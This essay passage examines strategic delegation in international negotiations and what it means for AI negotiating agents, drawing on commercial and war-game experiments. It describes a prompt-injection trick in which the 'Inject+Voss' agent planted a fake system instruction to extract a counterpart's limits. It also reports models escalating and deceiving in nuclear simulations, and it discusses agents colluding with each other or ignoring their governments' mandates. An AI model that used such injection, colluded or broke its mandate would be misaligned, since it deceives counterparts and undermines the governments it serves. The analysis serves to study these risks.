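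The best evidence from real talks concerns the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, used opinion polls to estimate what the parties in each national parliament would accept, and compared the treaty with the predictions of several bargaining models. Countries with a hawkish parliament and a moderately divided government did best, and those with highly divided governments did badly. Denmark came closest to getting what it wanted. A Danish government needed the approval of five sixths of parliament or a referendum to ratify the treaty, and the other governments had seen Danish voters reject the previous one, Maastricht, in 1992.

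This evidence comes from one treaty with fifteen members, and only a handful of cases combined a parliamentary constraint with a divided government. König and Slapin also build the advantage into their bargaining model by treating a constrained government as more patient, so their result shows only that a model with this assumption comes closer to the treaty's actual text. Denmark may have done well partly because its position was close to what the others would have agreed to anyway. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) similarly argues that the EU's frequent successes against the United States come from the bargaining power its institutions give its negotiators.

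### Exaggerating the constraint

A minister who can gain from having a hawkish parliament can also gain by pretending to have one. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaining about opposition at home "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation." The other side learns little from such complaints, as with the announcements in Fearon's model that carry no penalty for the speaker.

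B has to judge A's claim about what its parliament will accept the way it would judge an agent's limit that ministers might overrule. If the lowest share A's parliament will accept is either 40 or 60, B should offer 60 only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 60.

The claim can also backfire. If B believes A's parliament is difficult, it will worry that the parliament may reject even a signed deal. A deal that gives B 50 but has a one-in-five chance of rejection is worth only 40 to B, so B has a reason to ask for more. Putnam concludes that a negotiator should try to persuade the other side that this exact deal will certainly pass, but that one slightly worse for the negotiator's own side probably won't.

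A convincing claim therefore needs evidence the other side can check. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. The two-thirds rule is in the US Constitution, and the Panamanians could read the senators' speeches in the newspapers. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary, so the warning was about right. But the limit wasn't fixed, because the White House won over wavering senators with inducements such as public works projects, and it could have offered more of them to win votes for terms better for Panama.

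The other side can also try to change the domestic limits on a negotiator, as Putnam describes Japanese officials doing when they lobbied Congress and British diplomats doing when they courted Irish-American leaders. But governments are poor judges of each other's politics. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, appeared to give in reluctantly to American demands that he spend more. He privately favoured the policy and wanted foreign pressure to help him get it past opponents at home. Most American officials did not realise this.

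### The inspections dispute of 1962 and 1963

In talks on a nuclear test ban, the American and Soviet leaders both said their hands were tied. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. On 19 December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil.

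Kennedy (1963) welcomed the principle in his reply of 28 December, which the White House published the following month. He wrote that inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress" but because a reliable agreement depended on them. He thus mentioned the ratification constraint but denied that it was the only obstacle. This was sensible, because a president who blames everything on his legislature invites the other side to lobby it. According to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Bends on Nuclear Inspections*, Kennedy said 8 or 10 inspections were required.

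Khrushchev thought American officials had hinted that they would accept a number of inspections close to his own. When the American ambassador delivered another letter in April 1963, the State Department told him to say, if anyone asked, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four. By then the United States had come down to seven. That month Khrushchev told a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because he believed this would satisfy the Americans. He said he could not go back to the ministers for more.

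Neither side moved further. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests legal. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, but that doesn't show senators would have accepted a full ban with three inspections a year, which would have been much harder to defend. Perhaps the two win-sets never overlapped. But the sides were four inspections a year apart, and each leader cited a constraint the other couldn't measure. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

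Khrushchev's case is also evidence that dictators can plead weakness at home. He did so, and his complaint was at least plausible because he had already made one concession and gained nothing from it.

### Choosing a leader or delegate who is tougher than the voters

When a parliament is hawkish, it is usually for reasons unrelated to foreign talks. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli asked in 2007 whether citizens would deliberately choose a leader who is more willing to go to war than they are. In their model, a leader is biased towards war if he gets a larger share of the gains from it than of the costs.

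Suppose two countries are equally strong, a war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take 40 from the loser. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is 20 and its expected loss is 30, including the cost of fighting. An unbiased leader expects to lose 10 overall and stays at peace. A leader who counts gains double weighs a gain of 40 against a loss of 30, and would attack. The other country would lose 10 on average in a war, so it would rather pay him a smaller amount not to attack. He counts the payment double too, so 5 is enough to match the net gain of 10 he sees in war.

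The citizens' best choice here is a leader who counts gains triple. He demands 10, the most that the other country will pay. Any greater bias leads to war. War also breaks out if both leaders count gains double, since each then wants a payment from the other. Jackson and Morelli find that when payments can buy peace, at least one of two countries will choose a biased leader. When countries can't commit to peace, bias only adds danger. Baliga and Sjöström report that in this case, if each side's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth, two unbiased leaders coexist peacefully but two biased ones do not.

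A similar argument applies to climate agreements. In 2005 the economists Wolfgang Buchholz, Alexander Haupt and Wolfgang Peters modelled two countries whose voters elect the governments that later negotiate. As in Segendorff's model, a delegate who would do little if talks failed gets more from the other side, so voters choose politicians who care less about the environment than they do themselves. In the extreme case these politicians don't care about the environment at all, and the agreement achieves nothing.

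Few voters probably reason this way. People elect governments mostly for other reasons, and a voter who worries about the climate rarely backs an unconcerned candidate in the hope of a better treaty. A cabinet choosing a chief negotiator, or writing a mandate for an AI agent, is much more likely to make that calculation.

### Why a soft delegate can do better

In all these models, the other side needs the tough delegate's agreement. In talks among many states, the other states may be able to go ahead without it. The economist Bård Harstad showed in 2010 that the kind of delegate a state should send then depends on the voting rule.

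Suppose five states vote on a joint pipeline, and each will have to pay 10 towards it however it votes. The state proposing the project offers side payments to win votes. It needs all four other delegates under unanimity, but only two under majority rule. Suppose three of them ask for 20 each, and your state's delegate asks for 30. Under unanimity, the proposer has to pay your state 30, which leaves it 20 ahead. Under majority rule, the proposer pays two of the delegates who asked for 20, and your state is 10 behind because it still pays its share but receives nothing.

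Under majority rule, each state therefore wants a delegate who is slightly easier to please than the other states' delegates. If every state does this, the payments shrink until belonging to the winning coalition is worth little more than being left out. Harstad finds more generally that states send reluctant delegates when the required majority is large and enthusiastic ones when it is small.

This is the strongest argument against expecting hawkish agents everywhere, but it is weaker for negotiations between states than for those inside organisations. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so two neighbours negotiating over a shared gas field must both agree. Majority rule matters in bodies such as the EU's Council, which decides many questions by qualified majority. It also matters indirectly when the other states can sign a treaty among themselves and leave a difficult state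 out. A government might reasonably want a hawkish agent for border talks and a conciliatory one for negotiations in a trade bloc.

Some principals want a cooperative agent even when there are only two parties. In 1994 the law professors Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin asked why a client in a lawsuit would hire a lawyer known for being reasonable. Suppose two litigants get 50 each if both share evidence honestly, and 35 each if both fight over every document. If only one fights, that litigant gets 70 and the other gets 15. Each does better by fighting, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 35. They will probably never meet in court again, so neither can rely on future goodwill.

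But their lawyers will meet again and can lose business by cheating. If each client hires a lawyer with a reputation for cooperation, and each can see whom the other has hired before the case begins, both can expect 50. A client who finds that the opponent has hired a fighter can hire one too. This works only if the lawyer values that reputation more than anything one client could offer for cheating once. The client must also be unable to fire the lawyer halfway through and start fighting without the other side noticing.

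Hiring a cooperative lawyer is a commitment, just as sending a hawkish agent is. Toughness helps a party win more of a fixed amount, while a reputation for honesty helps when the amount depends on what the parties are willing to disclose, which in the gas talks could be the geological survey.

### Hawks who make peace

People often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that voters will accept a deal with an enemy more readily from a hawk than from a dove. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this in survey experiments, published in 2019, that varied whether a hypothetical president was a hawk or a dove. Hawks who sought better relations with a rival had an advantage with the public, whether the effort succeeded or failed. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and tended to see that hawk as a moderate.

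Voters who can't judge a treaty for themselves would be expected to have more confidence in one signed by a hawk. Suppose half of all possible treaties are good for the country. A dove signs every good one and 80 percent of the bad ones, while a hawk signs 60 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad. Voters should then put the chance that a treaty is good at 56 percent if the dove signed it and 86 percent if the hawk did. If they need to be 60 percent sure before they support ratification, every treaty the dove signs will fail and every treaty the hawk signs will pass, even though the dove signs 90 percent of possible treaties and the hawk signs only 35 percent.

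So a hawkish negotiator can sometimes raise the rate at which agreements are reached and ratified. However, the experiments measured opinions about imaginary presidents, and a leader whom voters would forgive for making peace may still not want to. Elections can also discourage hawks from making deals. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models voters who choose between candidates based on what they expect them to do in future. In this model, hawks may reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases they accept worse deals than doves would.

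### Whether governments want their hands tied

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states almost never bind themselves when it comes to war, though Schelling's followers often write as if states were constantly looking for ways to do so. States sign alliance treaties whose wording lets them stay out of a war, and they don't try to make threats believable by giving computers the power to start one. According to Reiter, even the Soviet Perimeter or "Dead Hand" system, which many accounts describe as a doomsday machine, did not have that power. Leaders would rather make a less believable threat than lose the chance to avoid the wrong war.

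Reiter limits this claim to commitments to fight, and expects people to tie their hands more readily where inflexibility does less harm. A failed negotiation over gas revenue does far less harm than a nuclear war. His evidence therefore gives strong reason to doubt that states would give an AI agent an irrevocable mandate in a military crisis, but weaker reason to doubt that they would do so in trade talks.

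But governments also often avoid constraints in ordinary diplomacy. *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* (Moravcsik 1994) argues that leaders care more about freedom at home than about leverage abroad, and use international talks to escape their parliaments and interest groups. Leaders negotiate in private, then present a finished package that legislators can only accept or reject.

American trade law offers a mixed example. In the 1960s American negotiators promised to abolish a method of calculating import duties, but Congress refused. Other countries became reluctant to bargain with negotiators who couldn't deliver what they promised. In 1974 Congress therefore promised to vote on trade agreements without amending them. It could still reject an agreement, and so kept whatever leverage that provides, but it could no longer demand more after the talks had ended.

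### What carries over to AI agents

Ratification affects bargaining in almost the same way when the negotiator is an AI agent, because the constraint comes mainly from the state. If A's parliament will reject anything below 40, B faces the same limit whether A sends an ambassador or a program. A democracy with a difficult legislature may therefore need a hawkish AI agent less than an autocracy, which has no believable opposition to point to. The government should also avoid giving its agent a stricter limit than the legislature's. If parliament would accept 40 but the agent's limit is 60, the state loses every deal in between.

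Harstad's result carries over too, since it depends only on what each delegate asks for. So does Jackson and Morelli's, with the bias separated from personal profit. A human leader is biased towards war because he profits from it, and he may go on profiting after the citizens want him to stop. A ministry could instruct a program to count gains double. The program would have no wealth to gain from war and no career to save by prolonging a hopeless dispute. But the human leader's personal stake also makes his threat believable. A rival would believe in the program's bias only to the extent that the state could prove nobody would edit it.

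Putnam gives another reason to be careful with fixed mandates. Suppose 45 percent of legislators would accept only treaty X, another 45 percent would accept only treaty Y, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either but prefer Y. Either treaty would win 55 percent against no deal. A ministry that polls its legislature before the talks will find that Y beats X, and might order its agent to accept only Y. If the other country can ratify only X, that order prevents a deal that both legislatures would have approved. A human envoy would probably ask for new instructions, so a program with a fixed mandate needs some way to do the same.

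A reputation for cooperation could also make an AI negotiator credible, but someone would have to build it. A lawyer's reputation works because the lawyer could lose future clients, an incentive that an AI program's developer has but the program itself doesn't. A company whose model had honored its agreements in thousands of commercial negotiations would have a valuable reputation to protect, and could fill the role of Gilson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyer. But that record would come from a particular version of the model under particular instructions, so the other side would have much less reason to rely on it after an update or a new mandate.

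The Nixon effect is the hardest to reproduce with an AI agent. Voters trust a hawk's treaty because they have watched the hawk oppose treaties for years. A ministry could publish tests in which its agent rejected nine out of ten bad deals, which might reassure legislators, but the ministry would have chosen the agent and written the tests itself. Most voters would probably still judge the treaty by the minister who signed it.

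## What AI agents do when told to bargain hard

A ministry that wants a hawkish AI agent might tell it to bargain hard. Strategic delegation benefits the state only if that instruction changes which deals the agent accepts or what the other side offers. The best evidence on whether it does comes from commerce, where researchers can run thousands of negotiations and compare the prices.

### Aggressive instructions in an office market

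Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the AI company let its Claude models trade on behalf of 69 employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the real goods.

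One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice because the other traders were coworkers. Afterwards, Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, so Anthropic could compare their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for each item they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the $6 difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, though that could easily be chance.

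In this market, an aggressive manner had no detectable effect, while a higher demand went with a higher price. The distinction is useful because people tend to treat the two as the same thing. But the experiment doesn't prove that demanding more is profitable, because someone selling a snowboard will ask for more and get more than someone selling a mug, however their agent behaves.

The finding about manner is also imprecise. The plausible effects of aggressive instructions on buyers, calculated from Anthropic's statistics, range from saving about $3 an item to paying about $4.50 more. The median item sold for $12, so a $3 saving would matter.

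Still, strategic-delegation theory would have predicted little effect here. The other agents couldn't see anyone's instructions, so a tough-sounding seller might have been bluffing. A buyer who disliked one seller's attitude could also look at hundreds of other listings. State B shares its gas field with only one neighbour, so it has more reason to put up with a difficult agent.

Project Deal therefore doesn't show what happens when an agent has a higher limit and the other side can see it, which is the question that matters most for states. Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving one model a limit of 30 in some talks and 45 in others, and showing the limit to the other side in half of the talks at each limit. In the gas-field example, the higher limit should raise A's share by 7.5 when B can see it and by little or nothing when B can't.

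### When the model matters more than the instructions

Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, and only one version led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

People represented by Opus each made about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the price differences may be somewhat overstated, since Opus might have been better at finding promising trades.

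This kind of advantage comes from skill. Opus and Haiku had the same instructions and minimum prices, so neither was more hawkish than the person it represented. A government that buys a better model may get a larger share of the gas without refusing any deal it would have liked, which makes buying one an attractive alternative to sending a hawk.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be chance. A foreign ministry has more analysts than an employee selling a bike, but it too sees only one version of each treaty, so it could easily be content with 45 when a better agent would have got 55.

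Another weakness of Project Deal is that participants chose their own instructions, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the others in other ways. Fixing this required a second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees from six offices each brought a book to give away, talked briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

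Project Swap also measured how well the agents knew what their principals wanted. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how often the agent would have ordered a pair of them the same way. The agents were right on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. The same problem would be damaging in a treaty negotiation, because an agent that wrongly concludes that its government cares more about gas revenue than about a pipeline's route will be tough on the wrong issue.

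Other researchers disagree about whether better models bargain better. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four leading models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side has more power. The humans adjusted smoothly to their situation, while the models took extreme positions within the range of possible deals and aimed for fixed points regardless of their leverage. Better models were no better at negotiating. Yale University has also announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale didn't name the models or say which one did best in its announcement.

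These results contradict Anthropic's less than they seem to. Anthropic compared a large model with a small one from the same company, in a market where agents also had to find trading partners. A model can be good at finding and closing deals but misjudge its own bargaining power.

That failing matters a great deal for delegation, because the same mandate can produce a hawk in one negotiation and a dove in another. Suppose A's agent always holds out for 60 of the 100 units from the gas field, and that B could make 20 alone. If A could make only 10 alone, an ordinary bargain would give A 45, so the agent is tougher than its government's position justifies. If A could make 50 alone, an ordinary bargain would give it 65, so the same agent is too soft.

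An agent must also keep to its limit. Shenzhe Zhu, Jiao Sun and others found in 2025 that AI agents trading for consumers and merchants sometimes overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. A government can prevent the worst of this with a few lines of ordinary code that block any acceptance below 45. But the code won't stop the agent from hinting that 40 might be enough, and B may then hold out for 40.

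### Warm agents and dominant agents

MIT researchers tested bargaining style on a much larger scale in a February 2025 competition (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each role-play. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair. The other two, over a rental contract and a job offer, each covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Including a preliminary round, the competition produced 180,098 negotiations.

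GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and arguing for one's own interests). Because an agent could score high on both, the study is a better guide to hawkishness than one that simply contrasts nice agents with nasty ones.

Warm agents earned more on average than cold agents in every type of negotiation when failed talks were counted. But in multi-issue talks that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less. Their advantage came entirely from reaching more deals. Dominant agents claimed a larger share of the money in single-price negotiations, even counting failed talks. They also had longer conversations, and long conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

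Whether the extra deals make up for worse terms depends on what a state gets when talks fail. Suppose a warm agent reaches deals in 90 percent of talks and gets 48 from each deal, while a cold agent reaches deals in 70 percent and gets 55. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in the competition.

| Agent | A's average if failure leaves A with 0 | A's average if failure leaves A with 30 |
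|---|---|---|
| Warm: 90% agreement, 48 per deal | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| Cold: 70% agreement, 55 per deal | 38.5 | 47.5 |

The cold agent is the better choice once A can make more than 23.5 alone. A government with good wells on its own side of the border can therefore use a ruder and more stubborn negotiator than one might expect from the competition's results.

Warmth may also be less important when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may stay at the table even if the other treats it badly, says Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. So the case for a tough agent is strongest when A can manage without a deal and B can't.

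Two of the competition's agents illustrate the difference between a harsh manner and firm bargaining. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and treat winning as all that mattered. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim much value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above everything else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It reached deals, claimed value for itself and left its counterparts satisfied.

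Therapist 2.0 was friendly in manner but fully committed to its principal's interests. A state that wants a larger share of the gas might do well to copy this by giving a polite agent a high limit.

What happened to The Art of the Deal is harder to reconcile with the theory of strategic delegation, which assumes that the other side won't refuse a profitable deal out of spite. Language models learn from human writing and may have learned from it to reject a profitable deal with a bully, even though one might expect software to be less spiteful than people. Or the ruthless agent may simply have demanded more than its counterparts could accept. Telling these explanations apart would require another test, in which a polite agent made the same demands.

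Some features of the competition probably favoured warm agents. The organisers ranked agents partly on how satisfied they left their counterparts, so every participant had a reason to write a likeable one. The organisers also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in general. The talks were one-off. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that warmth might matter even more when agents remember earlier encounters, as states do, though they did not test this. But a reputation for toughness could also grow with repetition.

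### Tricking the other agent into revealing its limit

One of the competition's best agents at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", relied on a trick that would rarely work on a diplomat. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one, and promised that the sender would not see the answers. When the other agent later proposed something worse than its own best offer, Inject+Voss used a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss and asked how it was supposed to accept that. Its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition.

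The attack changes how a government should write a mandate. Suppose A's ministry tells its agent that A could get 30 without a deal, but that the agent should refuse anything below 45. If B extracts both figures from the agent, B learns that the ministry itself would accept 31, and may wait for the ministry to step in. If the ministry gives the agent only the limit of 45, a successful attack reveals only that limit, and might even help A by showing B that the limit is real. But an agent that doesn't know what A could get without a deal is worse at judging unexpected offers.

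The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for every negotiation by working through its objectives, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent with the most points in the multi-issue talks used this method while hiding its reasoning from the other side. It also left its counterparts more satisfied than all but one other agent did. Careful human negotiators prepare the same way, but rarely as thoroughly hundreds of times in a row.

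### Profitable offers that the other side often refuses

A negotiator can make aggressive offers without being hawkish. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player privately values every other colour at between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns proposing a swap, and each gets three turns.

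The purpose-built program is Bayesian, which means it starts with a range of possible values for the other players' chips and rules some out as it sees which offers they accept. On each turn it picks the swap with the highest expected gain, which is the gain if someone accepts multiplied by the chance that someone does.

A simplified example shows why other players often refuse such a program's offers. Suppose the program has a blue chip worth 20 cents to it, and each of the other two players will buy the chip at any price below what it is worth to them. At a price of 40 cents, at least one of them accepts 89 percent of the time, and the program gains about 18 cents on average. At 65 cents, the chance of a sale falls to 63 percent, but the average gain rises to 28 cents, which is about the highest it can get. If both players refuse, the chip is worth no more than 65 cents to either of them,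 and the program's best next price is about 45 cents.

In the experiment, the Bayesian programs achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible total gain, depending on the version of the game. In the medium version, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent and groups of people 59 percent. GPT-4o made cautious offers that conceded a lot, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted them. People made offers that looked fairer, but other people refused them more often.

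Each type of player faced only its own kind, so this result doesn't show that hard bargaining wins. The programs' high score measures what three of them gained together, and one of them might not have beaten a group of people or language models. The program also has exactly the same goal as its principal, so its advantage comes from skill.

A refusal in this game also does little harm, since the players move to the next turn knowing more than before. Between states, a refused offer can delay an agreement by years or leak to the press. A program that treats the first refusal as useful information might work very well for setting hourly electricity prices across a border but be dangerous in ceasefire talks, unless its designers account for the risk that the other side will leave.

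The language models in the experiment date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried a newer one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which couldn't reliably propose valid trades. But in a later experiment, an agent built on the same model outperformed human traders in the same game. Much of an agent's ability to bargain evidently depends on the instructions and software around the model.

### What people want from an agent

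That later experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), tested how much control people want to keep. In it, 243 people played the chip game three times in groups of three, with a different kind of help each time. An "Advisor" suggested offers for the player to use or ignore. A "Coach" commented on offers the player had drafted. A "Delegate" played the turn by itself. Players could always decline the help.

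Forty-four percent of participants liked the Advisor best, and only 19 percent liked the Delegate best. But groups gained significantly more in total only when they had access to the Delegate. The AI's proposals were better than people's own in all three cases, but players with an Advisor or a Coach ignored the proposals or changed them to fit cautious social norms, and lost much of the benefit.

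States seem likely to have the same preference and have better reasons for it, because a minister risks a war or losing an election, while a player in this game risks only a few dollars. This preference would make strategic delegation less effective, because a hawkish agent's limit does little to commit a state if ministers can overrule it.

However, the Delegates in this experiment weren't especially tough. They found trades that benefited both sides, and players who were not using AI gained 21.6 percent more when others delegated. So the experiment is good evidence that people will forgo gains to keep control, but it doesn't show how they would feel about an agent whose main strength was rejecting offers.

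When people delegate, the way they write the mandate can matter. The economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra studied a market in 2025 in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained for them. Qian and colleagues report that outcomes varied more than when people dealt with each other directly. In the experiment, people's demographic characteristics and the way they wrote their instructions both affected outcomes, which Anthropic acknowledges is somewhat in tension with its own results.

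One possible explanation is that instructions set much more than an agent's tone. They can specify what to reveal, which issue to settle first and when to concede, and a study that sorts them into "aggressive" and "not aggressive" will miss most of this. If so, two ministries that want equally tough agents could send very different ones because different officials wrote the instructions. An AI agent might also follow badly worded instructions exactly, whereas an ambassador can correct them by using common sense or calling home.

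### Choosing a model to change the rules

The choice of agent can also affect the rules under which talks take place. In January 2026 the computer scientists Eilam Shapira, Roi Reichart and Moshe Tennenholtz described what they call the "Poisoned Apple" effect. They used the results of games between language models to estimate what each side would earn with each pair of models. They then worked out which model each side would choose, and which rules a regulator who cares about fairness or efficiency would choose in response.

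Researchers found that making another model available can greatly change who gains, sometimes even if nobody uses it. Suppose a mediator can choose between two procedures for the gas talks and wants the most equal split. Each side then picks its best available agent.

| Procedure | Split before A releases a new model | Split after A releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Written offers | 45–55 | 70–30 |
| Open discussion | 60–40 | 60–40 |

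At first the mediator chooses written offers, because 45–55 is the more equal split. State A then releases a new model that is very good at written offers but no better than existing models in open discussion. If the mediator kept written offers, A would use the model and take 70. Trying to be fair, the mediator switches to open discussion, where neither side has any use for the new model. This raises A's share from 45 to 60.

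The unused model works like a threat that never has to be carried out. Unlike the threat in Schelling's work, it works without B fearing it or A committing to anything, because only the person who sets the rules has to respond.

This part of the analysis applies to states only when a third party can set the rules. Two neighbours negotiating by themselves have no such third party. A trade organisation or a UN mediator would be closer to the model. The payoffs also come from stylised games about dividing resources, trading and persuading, so they are a poor guide to how much a state could gain.

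More generally, governments should look at all the agents available to each side, not just the ones they end up sending. In the earlier game of Chicken, making a tougher hawk available raised the chance of a clash. Now a model can do damage even if neither side sends it.

### Hawkish behaviour nobody asked for

In the commercial experiments, principals tried to say what they wanted. A model can also take a stance that its instructions don't specify, and war games provide the main evidence of that stance when the stakes are described as high.

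In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, published a set of simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states. On each turn a model could signal one intention and then do something else, so Payne could measure deception as well as escalation. He found that the taboo on nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. All-out nuclear attack was rare but did occur. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence.

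Payne found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and that conflicts sped up when both sides had a reputation for carrying out their threats. If the other side's agent responds to a credible threat by escalating instead of backing down, committing to a hawkish agent makes both states worse off, as when two hawks meet in the game of Chicken.

Payne also found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Real talks often have a deadline, such as the expiry of a ceasefire or the end of a summit, so a ministry that tested its agent only in open-ended practice sessions could approve a hawkish agent without realizing it.

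But a nuclear war game differs greatly from a negotiation over gas. The model plays a leader in a crisis, and it may be imitating the thrillers and strategic studies it learned from. The games involved only three models, and nobody in them would die or have to face the same opponent next year. Real leaders have usually been much more cautious with nuclear weapons than these models were. The results are better evidence that a model's stance can differ sharply from its government's than of what an AI agent would do with real authority.

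In the CSIS study, where models recommended force at very different rates, researchers gave each model a written foreign-policy scenario and a choice of responses, and varied which countries were involved. The models didn't face an opponent who could respond, so the study measured what a model would advise at a single moment and couldn't show whether it would concede in later rounds of talks.

Even so, their finding that models gave more aggressive advice to some countries than to others raises a problem that ambassadors don't pose in the same form, because an ambassador normally works for one country, while a single company's model could represent both sides of a dispute. Suppose A and B could each make 30 alone and tell their agents so. If the model bargains as if A could make 35 alone and B could make 25, Nash's rule gives A 55 and B 45. A would then have a hawk and B a dove, though neither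 government chose one and B would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

Instructions could offset such a bias if the government knew about it. The simplest check is to run the same practice talks many times with the countries' names swapped. If the side that gets 55 as "state A" gets only 45 as "state B", the model is responding to the name and not to the bargaining position. A ministry can test its own agent this way before every important negotiation, but it can't test the other side's agent without knowing that agent's model and instructions.

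## When the two agents side with each other

An agent can also fail its government by colluding with the other state's agent, meaning that the two cooperate at the expense of one or both governments. A state that sends a hawkish agent has particular reason to worry about collusion, because the agent's mandate has no effect if the two agents secretly agree to ignore it.

### How human negotiators help each other

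Human negotiators do a mild version of this. Putnam writes that they are "often in collusion", because each wants the other to get the deal ratified. A's minister might offer B a concession that is worth little to B as a whole but wins over the few legislators whose votes B's minister still needs. Each minister also gains when the other is popular at home. They may settle on an equal split mainly because both publics will readily accept it.

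None of this hurts voters who like the treaty. Moravcsik describes a less innocent version, the "executive cartel", in which leaders use international talks to strengthen one another against their own parliaments and interest groups. He argues that in extreme cases leaders may welcome international limits on their country even when the other side gives nothing in return, because the limits free them from opponents at home.

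*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) explains why a principal finds collusion hard to stop. In one example, a principal hires a supervisor to count the faulty pieces a worker makes. An honest report would let the principal pay the worker according to quality. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do best by reporting few faults and sharing the gain. The reports are then worthless, so the principal might as well not hire a supervisor.

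A negotiator is partly a supervisor, because it tells its government what the other side will accept. Suppose B would give A as much as 60 of the 100 units from the gas field, but A's envoy reports that 50 is B's final offer. B keeps the extra 10 and can reward the envoy later, perhaps with a job at the gas company. Tirole notes that such rewards are rarely cash, because cash would leave evidence. A company that hires a former official can always say it wanted the official's talent. Long relationships make these unwritten bargains easier to keep, so he expects organisations to move staff around, bring in outsiders to check their work, and give them fixed rules in place of discretion.

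An AI agent has no career to advance, and a government can start a fresh copy for each round of talks so that the agent remembers no past favours. This removes the usual rewards for collusion, but two AI agents may collude without them.

### Two mandates of 60 and a deal at 50

Suppose both states get nothing if the gas talks fail, and each has told its agent to refuse anything under 60. No split satisfies both mandates. The agents agree on 50–50 anyway, and both governments sign because 50 is better than nothing.

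When both states prefer the deal to none, the split itself harms neither of them. Each government has 50 that it would not have had if its agent had followed orders. A's ministry may have hoped to meet a soft opponent and take 80, but that was no longer possible once it met another hawk. If A could have made 55 without a deal, though, its agent would plainly have wronged it by accepting 50.

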